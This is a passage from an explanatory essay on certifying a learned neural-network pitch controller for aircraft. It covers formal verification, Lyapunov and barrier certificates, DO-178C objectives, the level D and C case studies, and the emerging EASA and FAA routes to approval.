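The ACAS Xu properties concern the network alone, but the pitch controller's main requirements concern the closed loop. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a separate line of research for such requirements, in which engineers write the specification over the states of a model of the controlled machine.

One method, closed-loop reachability, follows a whole set of states at once.

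1. The engineers choose a set of starting states, for example every combination of α between 4 and 5 degrees and a pitch rate between −1 and 1 degree per second.
2. A verifier bounds the commands the network could give in that set.
3. A model of the aeroplane turns the states and commands into a new set, which contains every state the aeroplane could be in a fiftieth of a second later.
4. The tool checks that α stays at or below 12 everywhere in the new set, and repeats the process from there.

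Each set must contain all the reachable states, so it is usually slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. If this excess widened the set by 2% at each step, the set would be 2.7 times its correct width after one second of pitch control and about 140 times after five. The proof would then fail even if the controller were safe. Tool developers put much of their effort into slowing this growth.

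Progress in this area has been steady, but few teams take part. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), which covers an annual competition for such tools, recorded speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools tackled 12 benchmarks in the 2026 round. The competition's largest long-standing benchmarks are a quadrotor and an aeroplane, each with 12 state variables. The quadrotor problem lasts 5 seconds and the aeroplane problem 2 seconds, with a new command every tenth of a second.

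Five seconds would be long enough to show that the aeroplane settles within three seconds after the pilot releases the stick. But the pitch controller gives 250 commands in that time, compared with 50 for the quadrotor's network, so errors have more steps to build up. No tool could analyse a whole flight this way.

### Certificates that hold for any length of time

Engineers can avoid the time limit by finding a function that summarises how safe or stable each state is. A Lyapunov function V is zero in steady flight and positive in every other state, and it must fall at every step:

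V(next state) < V(state)

If the controller reduces any deviation from the steady angle of attack by 2% per cycle, the square of the deviation falls by about 4% per cycle and can serve as V. If the condition holds wherever V is below some limit, an aeroplane that starts inside this region stays there and settles towards steady flight.

A barrier function B does the same for safety limits. It is positive in every forbidden state, here any with α above 12, and negative or zero in the states where the aeroplane may start. The engineers must prove that

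if B(state) ≤ 0, then B(next state) ≤ 0.

An aeroplane that starts with B at or below zero can then never exceed 12 degrees. The proof covers a single step, but it must hold for every state in the region.

For a learned controller, a suitable function is usually not known in advance, so researchers train a second network to act as V or B, join it to the controller and the aircraft model, and give the combination to a verifier. Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 show the current scale. One contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, where each proof must cover the entire bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 instances, half of them with counterexamples. The other concerns a Lyapunov function for a two-dimensional quadrotor model with six state variables. Two tools settled all 80 instances, proving 68 and refuting 12, and no other tool proved any.

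The quadrotor benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). This makes the problem easier for the tools, but the proof applies to the imitation, not the equations. An applicant would also have to bound the difference between the imitation and the equations, and between the equations and the aircraft.

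For the pitch controller, a certificate at one speed, altitude and loading needs little more than α and pitch rate, which is well within this range. Covering the whole envelope would add pitch attitude, airspeed, altitude and elevator position, for a total of six variables. Weight and centre of gravity, which change slowly but affect the response, would bring the total to eight, slightly more than either benchmark contains.

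### What a proof counts for under DO-178C

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows applicants to use mathematical analysis as verification evidence, including in place of some tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true. Applicants must justify the method's assumptions and show that the formal properties correctly express the written requirements. Agogino and colleagues recommend formal methods for specifying and checking properties as part of the evidence for learned components.

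The table assumes that the applicant treats the trained network as a design model that serves as the low-level requirements.

| DO-178C objective | What a proof could contribute | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements comply with system requirements (A-3.1) | A closed-loop proof that limits on the command keep α at or below 12 | Evidence that the aircraft model is accurate |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements (A-4.1) | A proof that the network has each required property | Requirements that nobody can state formally |
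| Low-level requirements trace to high-level requirements (A-4.6) | A link from each requirement to the whole network | Links to parts of the network |
| Program complies with high-level requirements and is robust (A-6.1, A-6.2) | The same proof, with an allowance for rounding and compilation | Some tests on the flight computer |
| Program is compatible with the flight computer (A-6.5) | Little | Tests of timing, memory and interfaces |
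| Statement coverage (A-7.7) | An alternative argument that verification covers every requirement and the program contains nothing extra | Evidence that the set of requirements is complete |

Proof contributes most to A-4.1, because this objective is to show that the design meets its requirements. A proof can show this for a network over the whole stated region, while testing can check only sample points.

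Proofs could also help check the network's conversion for the flight computer. A new version of the competition's specification language, released in 2026, can describe properties that involve several networks. The pitch team could therefore try to prove that the converted network's output never differs from the trained network's by more than 0.01 degrees, whereas replaying test flights would check only the inputs that occurred in them.

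### Where a proof can fail

A verifier cannot detect that a property is the wrong one to prove, as φ₂ showed, or that a property is missing. If a team proves the 12-degree limit but forgets to specify a limit on oscillation, the proof provides no evidence about oscillation.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the aircraft model. If the model overstates lift in ice, for example, the error can undermine both the proof and the monitor's limits. The engineers can reduce the risk by letting lift vary by, say, 15% and proving the property for every value in that range. This enlarges the sets and makes the proof harder, and they would still need flight tests to justify the 15%.

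**Rounding.** Most proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a flight computer rounds. In ordinary single precision, each operation can introduce an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its result. If the sizes of the 64 products in one unit's sum add up to 100, the sum can be wrong by about

64 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

and later layers may enlarge the error. For the pitch controller, the team can bound the total effect and prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.99 degrees where the requirement is 2.

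The verifier also makes rounding errors, which are harder to deal with. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 10⁻⁴ therefore earns full points but does not count against a tool that claims a proof. For example, on the 50 instances of an adaptive cruise control benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 34, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17. That makes 51, so at least one instance has both a proof and a counterexample, and the organisers penalised neither result.

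Such borderline cases matter little if the applicant proves each property with a margin much larger than the rounding error. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors, which speed up large proofs.

If the applicant skips tests because a verifier has found a proof, a bug in the verifier can hide a dangerous error. In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, made one such error, and NeuralSAT made 94. A new tool, Agate, made 955, most of them probably because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

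False proofs are also hard to detect, because the organisers penalise one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of image networks, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the competition results are not enough to tell.

DO-330, the companion standard on tool qualification, sets out how an applicant can justify relying on a tool. For level C software, a verifier that replaces other verification work needs only the lowest qualification level, TQL-5. The applicant must define what the tool has to do in the project and demonstrate that it does so, but need not show how its developers built it. At levels A and B, the same use requires TQL-4, which also covers the tool's development. Ladner and colleagues report that the developers of Vibecheck, which came second overall, created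 it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. That history would not rule it out at level C, but would be difficult to defend at level A.

Ideally, the verifier would write out its proof in small steps that a separate, much simpler program could check. The applicant could then qualify the checker instead of the verifier. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require such proofs eventually but do not yet.

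### Whether proofs can replace trace links

Proofs can give stronger evidence than trace links that nothing is missing. If engineers can express a requirement formally, a proof shows that the network meets it.

How well proofs can rule out unintended behaviour depends on how tightly the properties restrict the network. Suppose the pitch team proves that, for every input in the ODD,

|u(x) − r(x)| ≤ 1 degree

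where u(x) is the network's command and r(x) is the backup controller's. The team still cannot explain a hidden unit that becomes active at 8 degrees with the flaps extended, but has shown that no combination of units can move the command more than 1 degree from a control law that people have read and reviewed. If the property is false, the verifier can supply the flight condition in which the network strays too far.

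This band would not be enough, since a command could jump back and forth by 2 degrees without leaving it. The team would also have to limit how much small changes in the inputs can change the command. Katz and colleagues describe a suitable method, in which the verifier compares two copies of the network at slightly different inputs. The team might use it to prove, for example, that changing α by a quarter of a degree never moves the elevator by more than a quarter of a degree. The team would then need to prove, for the closed loop, that the aeroplane stays below 12 degrees and settles after a disturbance, at least at a good selection of speeds and loadings.

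Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP for a similar purpose. The benchmark's networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. The company regards checks of correctness and robustness as crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions. The properties to be checked include limits on the output for given ranges of input. Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026.

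For a network as small as the pitch controller, such a set of proofs could reasonably replace trace links below the high-level requirements at level C. It would protect against unintended behaviour better than a table linking 30 requirements to 4,801 numbers. However, the applicant would have to present it as an alternative to objective A-4.6, because the proofs do not create the links that objective requires.

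The proofs also do not provide the missing list of derived requirements, so the safety engineers would have to assess the whole band, assuming the network may do anything the proved properties allow. If they find that acceptable, the missing list matters much less. Otherwise, the team must narrow the band, which leaves the network less room to improve on the backup controller.

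## Cases carried out at levels D and C

Tests, proofs and controlled data each supply part of the evidence for a network. A few teams have tried to combine this evidence by taking a network through the standards' objectives one at a time. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich and a NASA contractor did this on paper for level D, then built two versions of a system that reads airport signs. Collins Aerospace brought the FAA a small network that recommends cruise levels. Failure of any of these systems would have major effects at worst, so they are easier cases than the learned controller.

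### Meeting every objective at level D

Dmitriev and colleagues wanted a way to put networks into service under the existing standards. In their level D analysis, they assume that the network does not learn in flight and that any conventional software around it follows DO-178C unchanged. They also treat the network as a design model, trained at system level.

DO-178C has 26 objectives at level D, and 13 of them concern development and verification.

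| Objectives | Number | Treatment in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Develop requirements, architecture and program | 4 | Engineers write the requirements in words and build the program as usual; the network needs no division into components |
| Review the high-level requirements | 3 | Reviewers read them; two objectives follow automatically because the same requirements serve at system and software level |
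| Test the program | 3 | Testers derive normal and abnormal cases from the requirements and run tests on the flight computer |
| Cover the high-level requirements with tests | 1 | Reviewers check that every requirement has a test |
| Separate software of different levels | 1 | Left out, because all the software in question is level D |
| Check parameter files | 1 | Left out, because the team does not treat the weights as a parameter file |

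The other 13 objectives cover planning, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the authority. They hardly depend on the technology, although large data sets may need special care in configuration management. The applicant's plans must also describe problems specific to machine learning as "additional considerations".

The related standards add little at this level. A network that runs as software on an ordinary processor needs no special treatment under the hardware guidance. If designers build the network into a logic chip, the rules on test coverage of the chip's design code do not apply at level D. The treatment of graphics processors is less clear because DO-254 has no specific objectives for them. Dmitriev and colleagues would treat them like other commercial processors but warn that chips with many cores pose a separate certification problem. ARP4754A's objectives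 treat each component as a black box, so system engineers can apply them to a network in the usual way.

The analysis is convincing, but mainly because level D requires neither links to low-level requirements nor structural coverage. Moving the training to system level also puts it under ARP4754A, which has no objectives written for training data. An applicant could therefore meet all 26 level D objectives with a carelessly chosen data set if the finished network passed its tests. This risk is reasonable when an error can have only minor effects.

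### An airport-sign reader at level D

The same researchers, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, then tried the method on a network in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The paper describes a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and considers three uses for the network.

- As an aid to the pilot, the system reads signs aloud. The pilot can still see the signs, so a failure is minor and the level is D.
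- As a safety monitor, it warns the crew about a "do not enter" sign and brakes the aircraft if they do not react. The pilot can override it, so the level is C.
- On an autonomous aircraft, its output helps to steer along the taxiways. The level is B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

The team built the first version, whose network had to process a 128 × 128 pixel image within 100 milliseconds and find at least 95% of the airport signs. Images of these signs were hard to obtain, so the team generated about 1,000 with the FlightGear flight simulator, in different weather and at different times of day, and kept 500. They used 55% for training, 15% for validation and 30% for testing. They also labelled about 50 real images from cockpit videos on YouTube.

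A detection counted as correct if the network gave the right type of sign and its box overlapped the true one by more than half. The final network scored above 99% on the combined simulated and real test images.

The team calls this score precision, but they calculated it by dividing correct detections by the number of signs present, which most engineers would call recall. If an image contains one sign and the network detects it along with two that aren't there, the score is still 100%. The team checked for false detections separately, using images of objects that have text on them but are not signs.

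At first, the network also did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The engineers examined its mistakes, found conditions with too few training examples and some badly placed boxes, and retrained it. This was sensible, but it made the test set part of development, and an authority would probably ask for a fresh one under EASA's learning assurance. The random split could also have put nearly identical views in both the training and test sets, because the simulator captured images of each sign from several positions.

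The real images are also too few to demonstrate the required 95%. Even if the network had made no mistakes on 50 independent images, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be about 3/50, or 6%, slightly above the 5% allowed.

Dmitriev and colleagues considered 11 of the 13 development and verification objectives, again excluding the two on separation and parameter files. They carried out seven, using written requirements, peer reviews and tests on a desktop computer. They did not carry out those on software architecture, loading the program on the flight computer and testing it there, because they expected conventional methods to work. The last of the 11 requires developers to send derived requirements to the safety engineers. The study was not part of a larger aircraft project, so all its requirements were derived, and there was no formal safety assessment to send them to.

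### The same system at level C

*Runway Sign Classifier* describes the system that Dmitriev and colleagues built for the second use, with automatic braking. A conventional monitor compares two level D networks, which they tried to make as different as possible.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which proposes locations and then classifies them |
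| Main image-processing layers | 19 | 50 |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the networks, and the team kept the data sets in separate repositories so that images could not leak from one to the other. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the team did not install the networks on flight hardware.

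The monitor forwards the first network's answer if both networks report the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives a score from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. The average overlap on the FlightGear test images was 0.66, and the team set the threshold at 0.32 so that the system would give an answer more than 95% of the time.

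This is a loose check. If two boxes of equal size sit side by side and one is shifted by a fraction s of its width, the overlap is

(1 − s) / (1 + s)

A shift of half the width gives 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33, which passes. That may be harmless for a system that only needs to identify the sign ahead. The team chose the threshold to keep the system available, but an authority would also want to know how much disagreement is dangerous.

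The second network achieved 100% precision on its test set. If precision has its usual meaning here, the share of reported signs that are real, a network can raise it by reporting only its highest-confidence detections. The study does not report what share of signs the network missed. More importantly for the safety case, it does not report how often both networks make the same mistake. Both receive images from the same camera, so glare or a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once, despite their different designs and training data.

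### The extra evidence for level C

The team also wrote 20 requirements for the data. They cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways position. Engineers tagged every image with the requirements it meets. A tool then made a table linking images to requirements, and charts showing how many images each requirement had. Reviewers checked the table by sampling.

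This is a practical version of the data tracing that Aravantinos and Diehl proposed, and it quickly reveals a missing condition. It is much weaker on combinations. The six properties can combine in

3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296

ways, but a data set can satisfy all 20 requirements without a single image taken in fog at dusk from the greatest distance. There is also a gap between the data and the system requirements. The system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away, while the data requirements mention only distances from 10 to 16 metres. Every link in the table could be correct and the gap would remain, because a reviewer finds it only by comparing the two sets of requirements.

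Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at D. They left out the objectives for source code because conventional methods can meet them. They report meeting 14 of the 23 directly, for example by reviewing the requirements and testing the networks. Another four concern testing the finished program, and they covered these by testing the networks on the development computer. They used the architecture to justify the last five.

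In its detailed analysis, the team names the architecture for only four objectives: derived low-level requirements, links from low-level to high-level requirements, test coverage of low-level requirements, and statement coverage. The fifth is presumably coverage of data and control coupling, which concerns how software components exchange data and trigger each other. The team did not analyze this coverage but considered doing so feasible with traditional methods.

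The argument from architecture is reasonable, because if one network has learned something unintended, the other is unlikely to have learned exactly the same thing, and the monitor will block the output. However, the architecture limits the effect of unintended behaviour without finding it, so the argument depends on how often the networks err together. EASA might also treat both networks as items within one machine-learning constituent and refuse the lower levels. No authority has had to decide, because the system was never part of a certification application.

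Two of the five items on this list are straightforward for the learned controller, because its inference program is small enough for a conventional analysis of coupling and one test achieves statement coverage. The applicant would still need an alternative for the other three. Proofs could help with the missing links and derived requirements, but test coverage of low-level requirements is harder because nobody can list the separate requirements that the 4,801 parameters express.

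The applicant could not simply copy the airport-sign architecture either. Apart from the limits on levels, a monitor that blocked 5% of outputs would reject 9,000 of the controller's 180,000 commands every hour. An elevator needs commands continuously, whereas a sign reader can output nothing until the next image.

### Recommended Cruise Level

Collins Aerospace had to persuade an authority to accept its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitudes to the pilot. Neither airport-sign study required this. In the function, a compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the function was deliberately chosen for a first trial. It is assigned level D because it only gives advice, and the pilot decides whether to follow it.

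Collins began with a white paper for the FAA that covered three subjects:

- the network's design, intended use and operational design domain
- the origin and selection of the training data, and the training procedure with its tools and settings
- test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the requirements for the function

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The FAA usually uses issue papers to settle new certification questions on particular projects. This one applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment.

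The network is easier to check than the learned pitch controller because it replaces an existing algorithm. Collins could presumably run that slow algorithm on the ground for as many flight conditions as it liked and compare the results with the network's. The pitch team has no existing algorithm to compare against. A pilot also has time to check a recommended altitude against the flight plan, whereas a wrong elevator command takes effect at once.

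The agreement also offers little guidance on the objectives that cause the most trouble at level C. In slides on machine learning assurance, Cofer (2023), also of Collins, called the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for networks. The FAA did not have to accept or reject this view for Recommended Cruise Level, because the missing traceability links do not matter at level D.

Bezzecchi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that the project showed that new machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. An issue paper settles how an applicant may show compliance, but the applicant still has to show it. Even an authorisation under a technical standard order approves only the equipment, and installing it in an aircraft needs a separate approval. No installation approval for the function has become publicly known since 2025, and it is unclear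 whether any aircraft flies with it.

### The approvals EASA expected

In a paper for a September 2025 rotorcraft conference, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA was already applying its guidance to applications from several manufacturers and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of that year. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named two likely candidates for the following 12 months, first a system that warns of runway overruns and then one that detects other aircraft.

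The expected certification date for systems that detect other aircraft has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean, the Swiss company that worked with EASA on the W-shaped process, applied in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. By April 2022 it had an issue paper from the FAA and the equivalent document from EASA. The company planned to certify its traffic detection at level C in 2023 and, in 2024, a level B system that would control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. CAPA's June 2026 brief, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, had spoken of a traffic-detection system that might be certified early in 2026, but it does not name the manufacturer.

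No public confirmation of that approval is known as of early December 2026. In September, EASA described its AI work to other aviation authorities and listed guidance, research and proposed rules, but no certified system. This is weak evidence that EASA has granted no approval, since it could have granted one without much publicity.

The agency has shown interest in other cockpit systems, though this does not amount to approval. Ryan reports that EASA chose ten finalists from 50 submissions for a competition at its September conference, and the audience voted for the winners. One finalist was a program that helps crews compare options during a decision. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker, so this too is an advisory system.

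EASA's July 2026 approval of Embraer's runway-overrun warning system should not be mistaken for the first approval of a learned system, which Dubois anticipated. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports that EASA approved the system after the Brazilian authority had done so. The system repeatedly calculates whether the remaining runway is long enough, using the aeroplane's speed, mass, flap setting and braking ability, and the state of the runway. Conventional software can do this, and the article does not mention machine learning.

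### How far these cases are from a control surface

The table sets the published cases beside the invented pitch controller.

| System | Level | Status | Protection against a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign reader that informs the pilot | D | Research study | The pilot can see the sign |
| Sign reader that can brake | C | Research study | The networks must agree, and the pilot can override the brakes |
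| Recommended Cruise Level | D | Means of compliance agreed with the FAA | The pilot can ignore the advice |
| Learned pitch controller | C for the network, A for the function | Invented example | The monitor must hand control to the backup in time |

The network in the pitch controller would have the same level as the sign reader that can brake, but an error that the monitor also misses would be catastrophic, whereas an error by both sign networks is a major failure condition. An applicant can therefore cite these cases as precedents for the evidence on the network itself, but not for the claim that a monitor can make a learned elevator command safe.

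Neural networks have controlled real aircraft, though not under civil certification. Dmitriev and colleagues cite NASA tests, reported in 2007, of a neural-network flight control system on a modified F-15. The system adapted to a simulated failure of a stabilator, a tail surface that controls pitch. The US Air Force has also let machine-learning programs fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board.

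These flights show that a learned controller can fly an aeroplane. But a research or military authority can accept a test flight because trained pilots are ready to take over and the aircraft stays within agreed limits, without having to find that every aeroplane of a type will be safe with passengers for its whole service life. A hundred test hours without a dangerous failure would support a failure rate of no more than about 3 in 100 per hour, while the limit for a catastrophic condition is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The F-15's system also adapted in flight, which the level D analysis excludes.

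## Agreeing a means of compliance with the FAA or EASA

Neither the FAA nor EASA has published a finished means of compliance for neural networks, so an applicant has to negotiate one for its own project. Both agencies will discuss a network that developers trained offline on labelled examples and froze before flight, if its errors would have limited effects. EASA currently considers such networks only up to level C. The FAA has not announced a fixed limit, but it intends to begin with less critical functions.

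| Proposal | EASA's Issue 2 | Draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, frozen network at level D | Open to application | Covered | Case by case, with one agreed example |
| Supervised, frozen network at level C | Open to application | Covered | Case by case |
| Any network at level A or B | Refused for now | Outside the scope | No stated ban, but at odds with starting small |
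| Unsupervised learning (no labels) | Level D only | Outside the scope | Case by case |
| Reinforcement learning | Outside the scope | Left to a second issue | Case by case |
| Network that keeps learning in flight | Outside the scope | Outside the scope | Not among the first approvals |

The learned controller belongs in the second row, if the authority accepts that the monitor and backup bring it down to level C.

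### The reasons for the limits

EASA gives two reasons for refusing levels A and B. It has little operational experience with its own guidance, and it cannot yet offer a method of showing compliance with some of the hardest objectives at those levels. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature, and EASA gives the generalisation bounds as an example. It promises to revisit the limits as experience grows.

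The committee drafting ARP6983 has similar reasons. In their slides for the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE say the ceiling guards against the uncertainties of a new technology, and the restriction to offline supervised learning further limits risk. They also say that applicants must still do a functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if the outcome is higher than IDAL C. The outcome for the pitch function is level A, so a strict reading could exclude the learned controller. But an IDAL is assigned to an item, so whether the standard applies should depend on the network's own level. The applicant would be wise to get the authority's agreement to this in writing.

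EASA's limit applies to every item inside the machine-learning constituent, including conventional ones. Suppose one conventional routine scales the sensor readings for both the network and the monitor. The routine must be level A because the monitor uses it, so including it in the constituent would exceed EASA's limit. The pitch team should write two separate routines, which also removes one way for the network and the monitor to fail together.

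EASA also sorts applications into three levels by how much authority the machine has, and Issue 2 covers only the first two. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who takes every action. At Level 2 it can act by itself while the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. At Level 3 it has full authority. The learned controller is hard to classify. A pilot can switch it off, which suggests Level 2, but nobody can oversee 50 commands a second, and a few metres above the runway the pilot would react too late. If EASA classified the controller as Level 3, Issue 2 would not cover it at any development assurance level. The applicant should settle the classification before doing much other work.

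### A standard that is still a draft

The joint committee had hoped to publish its standard in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's web page for its side of the committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information, the worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need all had a target date of 30 June 2027. Even if the committee meets these dates, applicants will have the objectives six months before they see an example of how to satisfy them.

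Publishing the standard would not make it an accepted means of compliance, because each authority must also recognise it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will come too late to support its rulemaking. EASA will recognise it only if it continues to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, keeps its end-to-end scope, and reflects practice across a wide range of industry. The FAA's objection concerns the kind of evidence the standard requires, and is harder to meet.

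The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, so an applicant who follows it fully will still need other means of compliance for both.

### EASA's route

If EASA's certification specifications do not adequately cover a novel feature, the agency can write a special condition, which adds requirements for that project. EASA and the applicant use a certification review item (CRI) to record a disputed or unusual point and how they will resolve it. Issue 2 of the concept paper says that EASA may bring it into a project through a CRI, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency has done so for several manufacturers. The concept paper also states that following it does not guarantee approval.

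EASA's September 2026 conference paper advises authorities to ask for the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and in-service monitoring plan before they discuss detailed approval routes. For the pitch controller, this would show early on whether EASA accepts the architecture, which the applicant needs to know before spending a year collecting data for a level C network.

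EASA is writing general rules on AI in two steps. It published the first Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes the notice as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. A regulatory affairs team quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says these are high-level requirements that are not tied to any technology and leave each sector's existing rules unchanged. The notice therefore does not specify how an applicant can show compliance with CS 25.671 or CS 25.1309.

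EASA plans a second notice in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026). EASA's plan for the task lists all related certification specifications, presumably including CS-25, among the texts it intends to amend. EASA's September paper mentions the first notice but not the second. An applicant who starts now should expect to finish under a special condition.

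The EU AI Act influences these rules but does not govern the aeroplane directly. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation to make new aviation rules take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data governance, human oversight and robustness. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives EASA some time but changes very little for the pitch team, whose obligations come from the certification basis of its own project.

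### What Proposed Issue 3 would change

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which it calls the last one planned under its current AI roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3 applications. On 5 December 2026, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still offered only the proposed version, so Issue 2 remains the safer basis for an agreement.

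mefby reports three changes that would matter to the pitch team. A constituent could be a small part of an item, which the draft ARP6983 already allows. Applicants could collect service experience by running a system in "shadow operations". The learned controller could do this by computing commands while a conventional control law moved the elevator. For Level 3 systems, an independent "operational oversight system" could do the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. The monitor in the pitch example does something similar, so EASA might accept it as the means of overseeing 50 commands a second.

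mefby also describes a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally asked what happens when a system goes wrong and given no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, an applicant who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set floor, and an EASA board would decide each case.

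This essay is the only easily found public account of the rule's details, and EASA's own summaries do not confirm it. The September paper says some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, but does not mention a reduction in level. An applicant should check the wording in the proposed text, and again in the final one, before relying on it.

The exclusion of catastrophic conditions makes sense if the account is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a learned controller prevents one fatal loss of control in 10 million flight hours and causes one in 100 million. On balance it avoids

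10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸ = 9 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour

and so saves lives. It also causes a catastrophe at ten times the permitted rate of 10⁻⁹. Without the exclusion, an applicant could trade one against the other, and the estimate of accidents prevented would usually be the softer of the two numbers.

The rule would not help the pitch team, because its network is already at the lowest level that ARP4754A allows for it. The rule would better suit a system whose worst effect is classified as major, such as a sign reader that can apply the brakes.

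### The FAA's route

The FAA began work on AI assurance later than EASA and has written less about it. Pham (2024) recounts in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* that an advisory committee urged the agency to start this work in 2022. The FAA appointed a chief adviser on the subject that June and began writing its roadmap in May 2023. The roadmap, published in 2024, sets out principles and leaves the means of compliance to individual projects.

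One of its principles separates learned systems, whose parameters are fixed in service, from learning systems, whose parameters keep changing. The FAA's first approvals will cover only learned systems. The pitch controller is a learned system because its developers freeze all 4,801 parameters. If the manufacturer retrained it every year on new flight data, each version would still be a learned system, but the applicant would have to show compliance again for each one.

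The roadmap also calls for applicants to use existing processes wherever adequate, and to start with narrow functions of low criticality. It suggests gaining experience with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo operations. A manufacturer could therefore fly the learned controller on an uncrewed cargo aircraft first. Only some of the evidence would carry over to another aeroplane, because that aeroplane would respond differently to its elevator and the network would need retraining.

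Where existing methods fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on others in an issue paper, as they did for Recommended Cruise Level. This is flexible, but every applicant starts almost from the beginning and cannot easily predict how long agreement will take. Members of Congress have noticed the same problem in advanced air mobility. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer et al., 2026) describes a bill, still under consideration in August, that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving the issue paper process. Draft text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the agency create stable policy on subjects that issue papers commonly address. Machine learning might eventually be one of them, but too few projects have involved it so far.

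As of early December 2026, no FAA policy giving a general means of compliance for machine learning is publicly known. On 28 September, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) covers highly automated aircraft in general and mentions machine learning only in passing. It classes automation as autonomous if the automation performs a task without supervision and the pilot has no means of performing that task. Turning stick movements into elevator commands fits this description, whether a network or a conventional fly-by-wire control law does it. Under the framework, autonomous automation should behave appropriately in all possible operating conditions. The network alone cannot guarantee this, so the applicant should present the network, monitor and backup together as the system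 that performs the task.

Two of the FAA's statements seem to conflict. The roadmap tells applicants to work within the existing system, while *Technical Discipline*, a 2024 FAA page on machine learning, says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The two are easier to reconcile for a concrete design. The hazard assessment, the architecture and the conventional items can follow the existing guidelines, but the network itself needs something new because there are no links from its requirements to its parameters.

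### Evidence about the process or about the network

The FAA's main worry about ARP6983 is that it focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network they deliver. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and demonstrate on the deployed system. The table lists them as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them, with invented evidence for the pitch controller.

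| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for the pitch controller |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | Average difference of 0.27 degrees from the reference commands |
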